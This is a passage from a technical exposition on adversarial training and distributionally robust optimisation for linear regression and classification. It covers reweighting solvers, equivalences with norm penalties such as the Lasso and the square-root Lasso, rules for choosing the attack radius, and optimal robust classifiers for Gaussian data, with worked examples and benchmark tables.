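For the squared loss, the robust loss is (|r| + ε‖w‖*)², where r is the residual. A separate variable for the norm doesn't make this smooth, because |r| has its own kink at zero. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use an identity that replaces a squared sum with a sum of squares. For positive numbers a₀, …, a_d,

(a₀ + … + a_d)² = the minimum of a₀²/θ₀ + … + a_d²/θ_d

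over all positive shares θ₀, …, θ_d that add up to 1. The best shares are proportional to the numbers themselves, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no others do better. For a = (2, 1), equal shares give 8 + 2 = 10, while shares of 2/3 and 1/3 give 6 + 3 = 9, which is (2 + 1)².

For ℓ∞ attacks, take a₀ = |rᵢ| and aⱼ = ε|wⱼ|. The robust loss of example i becomes the minimum over its shares of

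rᵢ²/θᵢ₀ + ε² Σⱼ wⱼ²/θᵢⱼ.

With the shares fixed, this is quadratic in w. Adding up the examples gives a weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty on the weights:

minimise over w: Σᵢ pᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + Σⱼ gⱼwⱼ²,

where pᵢ = 1/θᵢ₀ and gⱼ = ε² Σᵢ 1/θᵢⱼ. Substituting the best shares for the current weights gives

- pᵢ = (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁)/|rᵢ| for every example i
- gⱼ = (ε/|wⱼ|) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁) for every feature j.

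The algorithm alternates between solving the ridge regression and updating pᵢ and gⱼ. Neither step can raise the robust loss, because both minimise the same function over some of its unknowns. The paper's update formula omits ε from both sums |rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁, so code that followed it literally would in general converge to the wrong weights.

Suppose one example has features (1, 0) and target 5, another has features (0, 0.5) and target 2, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. If the current weights are (4, 2), both residuals have size 1 and ε‖w‖₁ = 3, so the attacker can raise both to 4. The updates give p₁ = p₂ = 4, g₁ = (0.5/4) × 8 = 1 and g₂ = (0.5/2) × 8 = 2. Each example involves only one feature, so the ridge regression splits into two:

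- w₁ = (4 × 1 × 5)/(4 × 1² + 1) = 4
- w₂ = (4 × 0.5 × 2)/(4 × 0.5² + 2) ≈ 1.33.

| Updates | Weights | Average robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2) | 16 |
| 1 | (4, 1.33) | 14.72 |
| 2 | (3.96, 0.83) | 13.82 |
| 5 | (3.72, 0.16) | 12.64 |
| 10 | (3.33, 0.007) | 12.29 |
| Optimum | (3, 0) | 12.25 |

The optimal weight on the second feature is zero because the attacker can erase that feature. Raising the weight by 1 lowers the second residual by 0.5, but it also lets the attacker add 0.5 more to both residuals. As w₂ shrinks, its penalty g₂ grows, which pushes w₂ further towards zero. w₂ never reaches exactly zero, so the user has to choose a threshold below which a weight counts as zero.

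The formulas divide by zero when a residual or a weight is zero, and both are common at the optimum. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore replace each aⱼ in the updates with √(aⱼ² + 10⁻²⁰), which also guarantees convergence. Under ℓ2 attacks there are only two terms, |rᵢ| and ε‖w‖₂, so all features share one penalty and no individual weight is driven to zero.

Solving each ridge regression directly takes about nd² + d³ operations. If P and G are the diagonal matrices of the pᵢ and gⱼ, and X has one example per row, the same solution is

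w = G⁻¹Xᵀ(XG⁻¹Xᵀ + P⁻¹)⁻¹y.

This form requires solving a system with only n unknowns and takes about n²d + n³ operations. For the wheat data, it requires about 12,000 times less computation.

When n and d are both large, either form takes a lot of computation. The conjugate gradient method then solves each ridge regression approximately, using about nd operations per inner step. An approximate solution is good enough because the next update changes the problem. In one test, 100 rounds of this version brought the loss to within 10⁻¹⁰ of the minimum, while 10,000 steps of gradient descent on the closed-form loss brought it only to within 10⁻⁶.

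### Speed and accuracy in tests

On the full wheat data, the reweighting solver finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY with its default solver had not finished after a day. This gap probably overstates the reweighting solver's usual speed advantage. Ribeiro and colleagues also timed regression problems of increasing size and included the commercial solver MOSEK. The times are in seconds.

| Features | Reweighting | CVXPY, default solver | CVXPY with MOSEK |
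|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 12.9 | 141.0 | 31.6 |
| 30,000 | 41.9 | 164.6 | 100.3 |

At 30,000 features, reweighting was about four times as fast as the default solver and 2.4 times as fast as MOSEK. The default solver took only slightly longer with 30,000 features than with 10,000, so its failure on the dataset with 55,067 features may have more to do with convergence than with size alone.

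Ribeiro and colleagues measured accuracy by R², the share of the variance in the target that the predictions explain. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of zero, and a negative R² means the predictions are worse than that. On the wheat data, adversarial training scored 0.35 and the Lasso, tuned by cross-validation, scored 0.38. Adversarial training used a default budget computed from the inputs alone, which works without an estimate of the noise for reasons related to adversarial training's link to norm penalties.

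They repeated the comparison on seven public datasets, with and without an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.2 on the test inputs.

| Dataset | Adversarial training, no attack | Lasso, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked | Lasso, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Diamonds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House sales | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
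| Pollution | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| US crime | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Wine | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Adversarial training lost at most 0.05 on clean data and did better under attack on every dataset, though the difference was small on diamonds and house sales. The abalone result is the most striking. The task is to predict the animals' age from eight physical measurements, which tend to rise and fall together. A regression can fit such data with large weights of opposite sign, which let an attacker shift the prediction a lot with small changes to the measurements. This may be why the Lasso did so badly.

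The comparison favours adversarial training somewhat, because cross-validation chose the Lasso's penalty for accuracy on clean data. Tuning the Lasso on attacked data would be fairer. Gradient boosting, a nonlinear method that combines many small decision trees, sometimes beat both by a wide margin on clean data, reaching 0.97 on diamonds and 0.87 on house sales.

The gains were smaller in classification. Adversarial training performed about as well as logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty, except on a binary version of the wheat task, where it was clearly better.

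### Choosing a solver

For a few hundred features, CVXPY is fast enough. For larger problems, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend

- accelerated projected gradient descent with a line search for most classification problems
- SAGA for classification with many examples
- reweighted ridge regression with exact solves for most regression problems
- reweighted ridge regression with conjugate gradients when n and d are both large.

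The advice on SAGA depends on a fast projection, but the accompanying code computes projections in plain Python, and SAGA's running time grows quickly with the size of the data. The code also requires the data to fit in memory and doesn't use graphics processors.

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) later reused the reweighting method for a problem in which the attacker divides a shared budget among the examples. Its solver, which covers only the ℓ∞ norm, adds a step that finds the worst division for the current weights. The derivation keeps the budget in the formulas where the earlier paper dropped it. In a synthetic test with ten features, the solver was faster than a general saddle-point solver at larger sample sizes and gave nearly identical predictions.

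*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to compress data into a few weighted sums, each involving only some of the features. The algorithm repeatedly solves one adversarial regression for each sum. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) adapts the reweighting to nonlinear predictors.

Ribeiro and colleagues left open the problem of classification with more than two classes. A user can train a two-class predictor for each class against all the others, and each of these problems is convex and fast to solve. But this lets the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each predictor, whereas a real attacker must choose a single δ that affects all the scores at once. Training against a real attacker with the multi-class logistic loss would need a new formulation.

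## When robustness amounts to a norm penalty

Norm penalties discourage large weights, which often makes a predictor more accurate on new data. Adversarial training also discourages large weights, because the largest change an attacker can make to the predictor's output is proportional to ‖w‖*. Sometimes the two methods are equivalent, because the worst-case loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the norm. Whether this happens depends on the loss and on how the attacker may divide the budget among the examples.

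### One budget per example or one for the whole dataset

Adversarial training gives the attacker a budget of ε for every example. A different attacker has one total budget c to divide freely among the examples, so that ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c. The table compares the two attackers on two examples with margins 0.5 and 5, when ‖w‖* = 1.

| Attacker | Margins after the attack | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
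| None | 0.5 and 5 | 0.5 |
| Budget of 0.5 for each example | 0 and 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Shared budget of 1 | −0.5 and 5 | 1.5 |

Both attackers can make changes of total size 1. The first wastes half of this on an example whose hinge loss stays at zero. The second, which has a shared budget, applies all of it to the example already close to the boundary and adds exactly c‖w‖* = 1 to the ordinary loss of 0.5.

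Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this holds in general for data that no halfspace classifies perfectly. The proof has two steps. First, the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, and changing example i lowers its margin by at most ‖δᵢ‖‖w‖*. The total loss therefore rises by at most c‖w‖*. Second, the attacker can reach this limit by spending the whole budget on one misclassified example, where the hinge loss rises exactly as fast as the margin falls. The worst-case total loss is therefore

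Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖*.

Minimising this expression trains a regularised support vector machine. The usual version penalises ‖w‖₂² instead of ‖w‖₂, but both produce the same classifiers as the strength of the penalty varies. If training with the standard penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂² gives weights w, the same weights are optimal against a shared ℓ2 budget of c = λ‖w‖₂. Choosing λ on such data therefore also determines the attack budget against which the classifier is optimal.

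The second step needs an example with a margin of at most 1. If no halfspace classifies the data perfectly, such an example always exists, because every choice of w and b misclassifies at least one. On separable data, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the robust loss. Suppose there is one feature, with x = 2 labelled +1 and x = −2 labelled −1, and c = 1. With w = 1 and b = 0, both margins are 2, so the attacker can lower one of them to 1 and the robust loss is zero. The penalised loss at the same weights is 1, and its minimum is 0.5, at w = 0.5. Minimising the penalised loss therefore keeps w small here, although the robust loss stays at zero for larger w.

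The result also covers an attacker who may change only one example, by at most c. This attacker causes the same worst-case loss, because dividing the budget among several examples never raises the total hinge loss more than using it all on one.

Per-example budgets that cover every attack with a shared budget of c must allow a change of size c to each of the n examples, for a total of nc. Xu and colleagues consider this far too pessimistic for noise, since it rarely pushes every example in its worst direction at once. Per-example budgets are the right model for a spammer, though, because disguising one message doesn't limit how much the spammer can disguise the next. The two models are easy to confuse. The abstract of *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) describes the equivalence in terms of a ball around each point, but the thesis itself gives the formula with a shared budget.

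Ginodi studied an attacker who replaces each example with a Gaussian cloud and chooses its shape, with total variance at most s². The attacker puts all the variance along w, so the score has standard deviation s‖w‖₂. With s = 0.5 and ‖w‖₂ = 1, the example with margin 0.5 has an expected hinge loss of about 0.54, compared with 1.0 under a worst-case change of size 0.5. In Ginodi's experiments, this method did about as well as a support vector machine, and slightly better in some cases.

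### Choosing the penalty from the noise

Xu and colleagues give two rules for using the equivalence to choose the penalty's strength from what the user knows about the noise. If the total size of the noise stays below c with probability 95%, then with the same probability the penalised loss with this c is at least as large as the loss on the noisy data. If the user instead has a probability distribution for that total size, the expected worst-case loss is the penalised loss with c equal to the distribution's mean, because the penalty is linear in c.

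The shape of the noise also determines which norm to use. Many people rescale features to equal variance before training, in effect assuming that noisier features can move further. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a perturbed copy of the other to estimate the direction and size of the perturbation.

They use the same idea to explain why regularised classifiers work on new data. Their proof pairs test examples with nearby training examples that have the same label. If every test example has such a partner, the test set is a perturbed copy of the training set, so the penalised training loss bounds the test loss. As the amount of data grows, the share of test examples without a partner goes to zero.

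The argument applies to classifiers of any complexity, but it needs a lot of data. It divides the input space into small cells and requires the training and test sets to fill them in similar proportions. With 10 features between 0 and 1 and a pairing distance of 1, there are about two million cells, counting each label separately. The bound needs more than a billion examples to guarantee anything about pairing 90% of them. The proof shows that regularisation works given enough data, but doesn't explain why it works on a few hundred examples.

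### Robust least squares and the square-root Lasso

In regression without an offset, let X be the matrix with one example per row. The residuals form a vector r = Xw − y. If the attacker adds a matrix Δ to X, the residuals become r + Δw. The attacker chooses Δ to make this vector as long as possible, and the maximum length depends on the limit on Δ.

| Limit on Δ | Worst-case length of the residual vector |
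|---|---|
| The squares of all the entries add up to at most c² | ‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₂ |
| Each column has ℓ2 length at most c | ‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₁ |
| Each row has norm at most ε | √(Σᵢ (\|rᵢ\| + ε‖w‖*)²) |

The first row is a form of the robust least squares of El Ghaoui and Lebret. By the triangle inequality, the new residual vector has length at most ‖r‖₂ + ‖Δw‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₂. The attacker reaches this bound with Δ = c·uwᵀ/‖w‖₂, where u = r/‖r‖₂ is the direction of the original residual vector. If the attacker may also change the targets within the same limit, √(‖w‖₂² + 1) replaces ‖w‖₂.

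In the second row each feature has its own budget, which all the examples share. This fits data where a separate instrument measures each feature. Δw is the sum of the columns weighted by w, so its length is at most c‖w‖₁. The attacker reaches this bound by setting column j to c·sign(wⱼ)u. The resulting training problem is the square-root Lasso, which minimises

√((1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ²) + λ‖w‖₁.

The ordinary Lasso has the same penalty but doesn't take the square root. The two expressions match when c = λ√n. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use one symbol for both c and λ, so converting a penalty into a column budget with their formulas requires an extra factor of √n.

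The third row is adversarial training, because squaring the length and dividing by n gives the average robust squared loss. Neither step changes which weights are best. The norm can't be moved outside the sum here, since every example has its own budget.

The attacks in the first two rows change each example in proportion to its residual, so the examples the model already predicts worst receive most of the perturbation.

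### Moving probability mass

A Wasserstein ball includes both kinds of budget as special cases. Treat the training data as a probability distribution with mass 1/n on each example. An attacker can turn it into another distribution by moving mass. The Wasserstein distance of order p between two distributions is the p-th root of the average of (distance moved)^p, when mass is moved from one to the other in the way that makes this average smallest. For order ∞ it is the greatest distance that any of the mass has to move. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of the data. Choosing weights that minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution in such a set is *distributionally robust optimisation*.

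Stefansson and colleagues studied this problem for linear regression with the squared loss, allowing the attacker to move inputs but not targets. They proved that for every order p from 2 to ∞, the worst expected loss is

the maximum of (1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖*)² over all budgets t₁, …, tₙ ≥ 0 with (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ^p ≤ ε^p.

For order ∞ the constraint is that no tᵢ exceeds ε. The attacker then gives every example the full ε, and the problem is adversarial training. For order 2 the best budgets are proportional to the residuals, which gives

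(√((1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ²) + ε‖w‖*)².

If the ℓ∞ norm measures distance, ‖w‖* is the ℓ1 norm, and the weights that minimise this expression are those of the square-root Lasso with λ = ε. (The paper's corollary on the special cases omits the factor 1/n for order ∞, but its main theorem includes it.)

The table shows how the attacker divides the budget between two examples with residuals 1 and 3, when ‖w‖* = 1 and ε = 1.

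| Order | Budgets | Mean worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 and 1.34 | 10.47 |
| 4 | 0.85 and 1.10 | 10.13 |
| ∞ | 1 and 1 | 10 |

A low order lets the attacker concentrate on the badly predicted example, which raises the mean loss. The difference is small here, and the ordinary mean loss is 5.

The theorem isn't obvious, because an attacker who moves probability mass could split one example into several pieces and send them to different places. Splitting doesn't help when p is at least 2. Moving an example by t costs v = t^p, and the loss it causes, as a function of this cost, is

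r² + 2|r|‖w‖* v^(1/p) + ‖w‖*² v^(2/p).

Both exponents are at most 1, so each extra unit of cost adds no more loss than the one before. The attacker therefore does at least as well by spreading the cost evenly over an example's mass as by dividing it unevenly.

For orders below 2, splitting makes the worst-case loss infinite unless all the weights are zero. With order 1, radius 1 and ‖w‖* = 1, the attacker can move one ten-thousandth of the mass by a distance of 10,000. The average distance moved is then 1, which the radius allows, and the expected squared loss rises by about 10,000. Moving a smaller piece farther raises it even more.

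Because the hinge loss grows only linearly, its worst expected value over a ball of order 1 and radius ε is finite. It equals the ordinary average plus ε‖w‖*, even for separable data. In the earlier example with two margins of 2, the attacker can move a thousandth of the mass by a distance of 500, far onto the wrong side of the boundary. The average distance moved is then 0.5, and the expected loss rises by 0.499, just below the penalty of 0.5. An attacker who must move whole examples can't do this, which is why Xu and colleagues need their condition on the data.

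### How the radius shapes the solution

A two-example dataset from the previous section shows how ℓ∞ adversarial training changes the weights as the radius grows. One example has features (1, 0) and target 5, and the other has features (0, 0.5) and target 2.

| Radius ε | Optimal weights |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | (5, 4) |
| 0.3 | (5, 1.92) |
| 0.4 | (4.23, 0) |
| 0.5 | (3, 0) |
| 0.6 | (1.54, 0) |
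| 0.714 or more | (0, 0) |

At a small radius the weights fit both targets exactly, as they would without an attacker. As the radius grows, the weight on the weak second feature reaches zero first, and at a large radius every weight is zero, so the prediction doesn't depend on the input.

**Small radius.** When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training picks the one with the smallest dual norm whenever ε is at most

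1/(n‖α‖∞),

where α is the vector that maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1 in the attacker's norm. They assume that no example's features are a linear combination of the others'. In the small dataset α is (1, 2), so the threshold is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25.

A single training example shows why there is a threshold. Let the target be 1 and the input have ℓ2 length 1. Under ℓ2 attacks, the best w is a multiple a of the input, with a between 0 and 1, and the square root of the robust loss is 1 − a + εa. This is linear in a with slope ε − 1, so the optimum is a = 1 for every ε below 1 and a = 0 for every ε above 1. Ridge regression minimises (1 − a)² + λa², so its solution is a = 1/(1 + λ), which fits the target exactly only when λ = 0. In a simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of adversarial training fell abruptly to zero at the predicted radius,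 while the errors of ridge regression and the Lasso approached zero gradually.

Stefansson and colleagues extended the result to Wasserstein balls. The threshold is the same for every order above 2. For order 2, it is 1/(√n‖α‖₂), which is at least as large and usually larger. In the small dataset, the square-root Lasso fits the targets exactly up to a radius of 0.316.

If the targets are noisy, a model trained with a radius below the threshold reproduces their noise. In the wheat data, with 1,000 genetic markers, Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training with a well-chosen radius predicted much better than the weights of smallest ℓ1 norm that fit the data exactly. The difference mostly disappeared as they added markers.

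They also bound how much an attack on new data can hurt a model that fits its training data exactly. The bound contains the threshold and the robust training loss. Since all the training residuals are zero, the robust training loss at radius ε is ε²‖w‖*². The threshold then cancels out, and an attack of size ε raises the root-mean-square error by at most ε‖w‖*. This already follows from the limit on how far an attack can move any prediction, so the bound adds no guarantee about robustness on new data.

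**Large radius.** The zero vector is optimal exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, with the numerator in the attacker's norm. To first order, a small step w from zero lowers the sum of squared residuals by 2w·(Xᵀy), while the attacker raises it by 2ε‖w‖*‖y‖₁. A step in some direction reduces the worst-case loss only if ‖Xᵀy‖ exceeds ε‖y‖₁. For the small dataset, Xᵀy is (5, 1), so the limit is 5/7 ≈ 0.714. In practice, this limit is the largest radius worth trying. For a Wasserstein ball of order p, the limit is ‖Xᵀy‖/(n^(1/p)‖y‖_q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

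Training against ℓ∞ attacks can set individual weights to zero, while training against ℓ2 attacks generally sets either all of them to zero or none. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* shows both effects on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. As the attack radius grew, the weights under ℓ∞ attacks reached zero one after another, almost as they do in the Lasso. Under ℓ2 attacks, the weights resembled those of ridge regression until the radius reached about 0.3, where all ten dropped to zero together.

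The resemblance to the Lasso is sometimes exact. Suppose every feature has mean zero, all the targets are positive and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Every |rᵢ| is then yᵢ − w·xᵢ, and the average of these is the mean target ȳ. Expanding the square gives

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁)² = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + (ε‖w‖₁ + ȳ)² − ȳ².

The right-hand side is the ordinary squared loss plus a term that grows with ‖w‖₁. Ribeiro and colleagues show that its minimiser is therefore also a Lasso solution for some penalty λ, though no simple formula converts ε into λ. The match is only approximate when residuals have both signs.

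### Setting the radius without knowing the noise

Suppose the targets follow y = Xw₀ + e, where w₀ contains the true weights and e is random noise. A common measure of accuracy is the in-sample error, (1/n)‖X(ŵ − w₀)‖₂², the mean squared difference between the fitted and noise-free values at the training inputs. The standard guarantee for the Lasso requires a penalty λ above 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/n. This threshold doubles if the noise doubles, so the user needs to know how noisy the targets are before choosing λ.

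For ℓ∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues require instead that

ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁.

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the limit stays the same. The in-sample error is then at most

8ε‖w₀‖₁(‖e‖₁/n + 10ε‖w₀‖₁).

The noise still affects the error, but not the choice of radius. Statisticians call a method with this property *pivotal*, and the square-root Lasso was designed to have it. Stefansson and colleagues proved that the property holds for Wasserstein balls of every order from 2 to ∞, which suggests that it comes from the robust formulation rather than the details of either method.

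A user doesn't know e, but can replace it with simulated Gaussian noise of any size and compute a radius from the inputs alone. Adversarial training on the wheat data could therefore use a default budget. In an earlier test on the same data, Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training with a radius chosen this way predicted about as well as a Lasso tuned by five-fold cross-validation.

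Stefansson and colleagues give two error rates. Both assume independent Gaussian noise of constant variance and features of absolute value at most M, and both use a radius proportional to M√(log(d)/n).

- **Slow rate.** The in-sample error shrinks like 1/√n, even if the features are strongly correlated.
- **Fast rate.** The error shrinks like 1/n if, in addition, the attacks are ℓ∞, only s of the true weights are nonzero, and X satisfies a restricted eigenvalue condition.

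Under the restricted eigenvalue condition, any change to the weights that falls mostly on a few features must noticeably change the predictions. Two nearly identical features violate this condition, because raising one weight and lowering the other leaves the predictions almost unchanged.

Simulations matched both rates. With ten independent features, five of them relevant, the error fell like 1/n. With two correlated features it fell like 1/√n. The results were similar for orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞, so the theory and these tests give little reason to prefer one order over another.

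The constants in the theorem are large. For data the size of the full wheat set, with markers scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the slow-rate guarantee at 80% confidence requires an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.59. At that radius, an attacker could move every marker by more than a quarter of its range. The theorem is more useful for showing how the radius should change with n and d than for choosing its value.

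The radius must also not be too small. For large n, the guarantee requires a radius above the threshold for fitting the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove this by contradiction. A model that reproduces the noisy targets has an in-sample error equal to the mean squared noise, which doesn't shrink as n grows. If the guarantee applied to that model, this error would go to zero.

### Attacks and sampling error together

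Adversarial training protects against changes to the inputs, but it treats the training sample as a perfect representation of the population. With little data this leads to overfitting, so the robust error can be much higher on new data than on the training data. Increasing ε is a poor remedy because adversarial training corresponds to a Wasserstein ball of order ∞, in which no mass may move further than ε. Even a small chance of an input far from all the training examples therefore puts the true distribution outside the ball. Adversarial training also doesn't account for labels that may be unrepresentative.

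Selvi and colleagues use separate balls for the attack and for uncertainty about the data distribution. The test inputs come from the worst distribution in an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius τ around the training data, and the attacker may then perturb each input by up to ε. Within the Wasserstein ball, mass may also move to the opposite label, which adds κ to the distance moved.

The combined problem stays convex because the attacked logistic loss is an ordinary convex function of the margin that never changes faster than the margin does. Let mᵢ be the margin of example i before the attack. Using the same norm for the attack and for the movement of mass, the program is

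minimise τλ + (1/n)(s₁ + … + sₙ)

over w, λ and s₁, …, sₙ, subject to

- log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖* − mᵢ)) ≤ sᵢ for every example i
- log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖* + mᵢ)) − κλ ≤ sᵢ for every example i
- ‖w‖* ≤ λ.

The first constraint covers the example with its given label, and the second covers the same example with its label flipped. If flipping is too expensive to matter, the best λ is ‖w‖*, and the program minimises

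(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖* − mᵢ)) + τ‖w‖*.

The norm appears inside the loss to account for the attacker, as in ordinary adversarial training. It also appears outside the loss to account for sampling error, and this second term applies however well the model fits.

Allowing label flips limits the model's overconfidence. Without an attack, flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its logistic loss by exactly m, so a flip is worthwhile when m exceeds κλ. The worst-case distribution therefore flips the labels of the examples the model classifies most confidently.

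### Why a second ball makes the problem hard

A large ball makes the predictor overcautious. Selvi and colleagues shrink the set of possible distributions by using an auxiliary dataset, such as synthetic data or data from a related population. If the true distribution lies within τ of the training data and within τ̂ of the auxiliary data, the defender can ignore every distribution outside the intersection of the two balls.

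With one ball, the attacker incurs a penalty of λ per unit of distance from the original example. The loss never rises faster than ‖w‖* per unit, so if λ is at least ‖w‖*, the attacker gains nothing by moving the example, and one constraint per label is enough. With two balls, the attacker incurs penalties for distance from both a training example and an auxiliary example. The worst input may then be at neither of them, and finding it means maximising a convex loss minus two distance penalties.

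Selvi and colleagues rewrite this as a two-stage robust program, in which some of the defender's unknowns may depend on the attacker's choice. They state that the problem is NP-hard even with one example in each dataset and no attack on the inputs.

The extra unknowns come from the shape of the loss. The logistic loss is the maximum of its tangent lines. For each tangent line, the defender can bound the attacker's gain by splitting the weights into two parts, one for each ball. The best split can differ from line to line, and there are infinitely many lines. The relaxation that Selvi and colleagues solve uses a single split w = v + z for all of them. When training example i and auxiliary example j share the label y, it requires

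log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖* − y(v·xᵢ + z·x̂ⱼ))) ≤ sᵢ + ŝⱼ, with ‖v‖* ≤ λ and ‖z‖* ≤ λ̂,

where ŝⱼ and λ̂ play the same roles for the auxiliary data as sᵢ and λ do for the training data. Similar constraints cover changed labels, and every pair of examples has its own split for each label. The relaxation is convex. It gives the defender fewer options than the exact problem, so it can only overestimate the worst-case loss. Setting z = 0 and λ̂ = 0 ignores the auxiliary data, so the defender never has to use data that don't help.

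The hardness result can apply only to exact or extremely accurate solutions. Selvi and colleagues cite a proof that the problem over two balls is tractable when the loss is a maximum of concave functions, which include linear functions. The maximum of fewer than a hundred tangent lines stays within 0.001 of the logistic loss everywhere, so a convex program with a separate split for each line would solve the problem to that accuracy. This program would be much larger than the relaxation, which already has two loss constraints for every pair of examples, or two million for two datasets of 1,000.

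### Results with both kinds of protection

Selvi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using 1,000 training images from MNIST and 1,000 auxiliary images of digits written by other people. The table shows the average error on test images over 25 repetitions. "Mixed data" means adversarial training on a weighted mixture of the two datasets.

| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, mixed data | Adversarial, one ball | Adversarial, two balls |
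|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55% | 1.55% | 1.19% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| ℓ1, size 68/255 | 2.17% | 1.84% | 1.33% | 0.66% | 0.57% |
| ℓ2, size 128/255 | 99.93% | 3.36% | 2.54% | 2.40% | 2.12% |
| ℓ∞, size 8/255 | 100.00% | 2.60% | 2.38% | 2.20% | 1.95% |

Adversarial training removes almost all of the damage from the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and the Wasserstein balls give a smaller further gain. Without an attack, the single ball more than halves the error, so reducing overfitting accounts for much of its benefit. Ordinary logistic regression probably has such extreme errors because it has no penalty. If some pixels are blank in every training image, the training data doesn't limit their weights, and an attacker can exploit those weights.

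The method with two balls had the lowest average error on all ten public datasets mentioned earlier, and the method with one ball had the second lowest. Compared with adversarial training alone, using two balls reduced the error by between 0.4 percentage points, on spam, and 12.5 points, on hearing-disorder records, where it fell from 21.5% to 9.0%. Adversarial training alone was slightly worse than ordinary logistic regression on three of the datasets, including the hearing-disorder records. With so few training examples, protecting against an unrepresentative sample can matter more than protecting against the attack.

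The comparison between one ball and two isn't entirely even, because the method with two balls had indirect access to more data. The auxiliary data for these ten datasets came from a generator fitted to three times as many real examples as the training set contained. On all ten datasets, the method with one ball beat adversarial training on the mixed data without this access.

All the methods were given the size and norm of the attack, and the radii of the balls were chosen by cross-validation. Theory offers little help in choosing them. The radius of a ball guaranteed to contain the true distribution shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so with d = 100 features, halving it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as much data.

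## The best linear defence for Gaussian data, and what it costs

Certified radii give the exact robust error on a particular set of examples, but the error on new data depends on the distribution of the examples. When each class follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution, there are formulas for the robust error on new data and for the weights that minimise it. A defender can use these to calculate exactly how much ordinary accuracy they lose by making the predictor robust.

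### The robust error as a normal probability

Suppose the two classes are equally likely, have means μ and −μ, and share a covariance matrix V, which records the variance of each feature and how the features vary together. The classifier has weights w and needs no offset, because the classes are mirror images of each other. The margin y(w·x) of a random example then follows a normal distribution with mean w·μ and variance wᵀVw. The worst attack subtracts ε‖w‖* from every margin, so the robust error is

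Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖*)/√(wᵀVw)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary error. The best weights make the fraction as large as possible.

Given unlimited data, adversarial training with the hinge or logistic loss finds these weights, up to scale. *Provable Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues) proves this for independent features of equal variance. If two sets of weights give the margin the same variance, the set with the higher average margin after the attack has both a lower expected loss and a lower robust error. A convex program can therefore minimise the robust error here, but not for data in general.

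### The best weights come from a projection

Suppose the attacker picks one allowed shift δ, subtracts it from every positive example and adds it to every negative one. The class means become μ − δ and −(μ − δ). Even the best possible classifier, linear or not, then has an error of Φ(−D), where

D = √((μ − δ)ᵀV⁻¹(μ − δ))

is half the distance between the new means, measured in standard deviations. The most harmful shift of this kind, δ₀, brings the means closest together. Finding δ₀ is a convex projection, because it is the point of the perturbation set nearest to μ in this distance. With D₀ as the distance for δ₀, no classifier can have a robust error below Φ(−D₀).

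The linear classifier with weights w = V⁻¹(μ − δ₀) reaches this bound. Since δ₀ is the nearest allowed point to μ, moving from δ₀ towards any other allowed δ can't reduce the distance to μ. This implies w·δ ≤ w·δ₀, so δ₀ is the worst perturbation against these weights, and ε‖w‖* = w·δ₀. The numerator of the fraction is then D₀² and the denominator is D₀, so the robust error is Φ(−D₀).

If μ lies in the perturbation set, the attacker can make the two classes coincide, and no classifier does better than guessing. Shi and Ding give an example with images of 19 × 19 pixels, where the classes differ only in the central pixel and ‖μ‖₂ is 4. An ℓ2 budget of 5.7 allows a change of 0.3 in every pixel, and a random change of that length is hardly visible. But because 5.7 is more than 4, an attacker can erase the difference between the classes by changing only the central pixel.

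### Independent features of equal variance

When the features are independent and each has variance σ², the projection uses ordinary distance, and the best weights are proportional to μ − δ₀.

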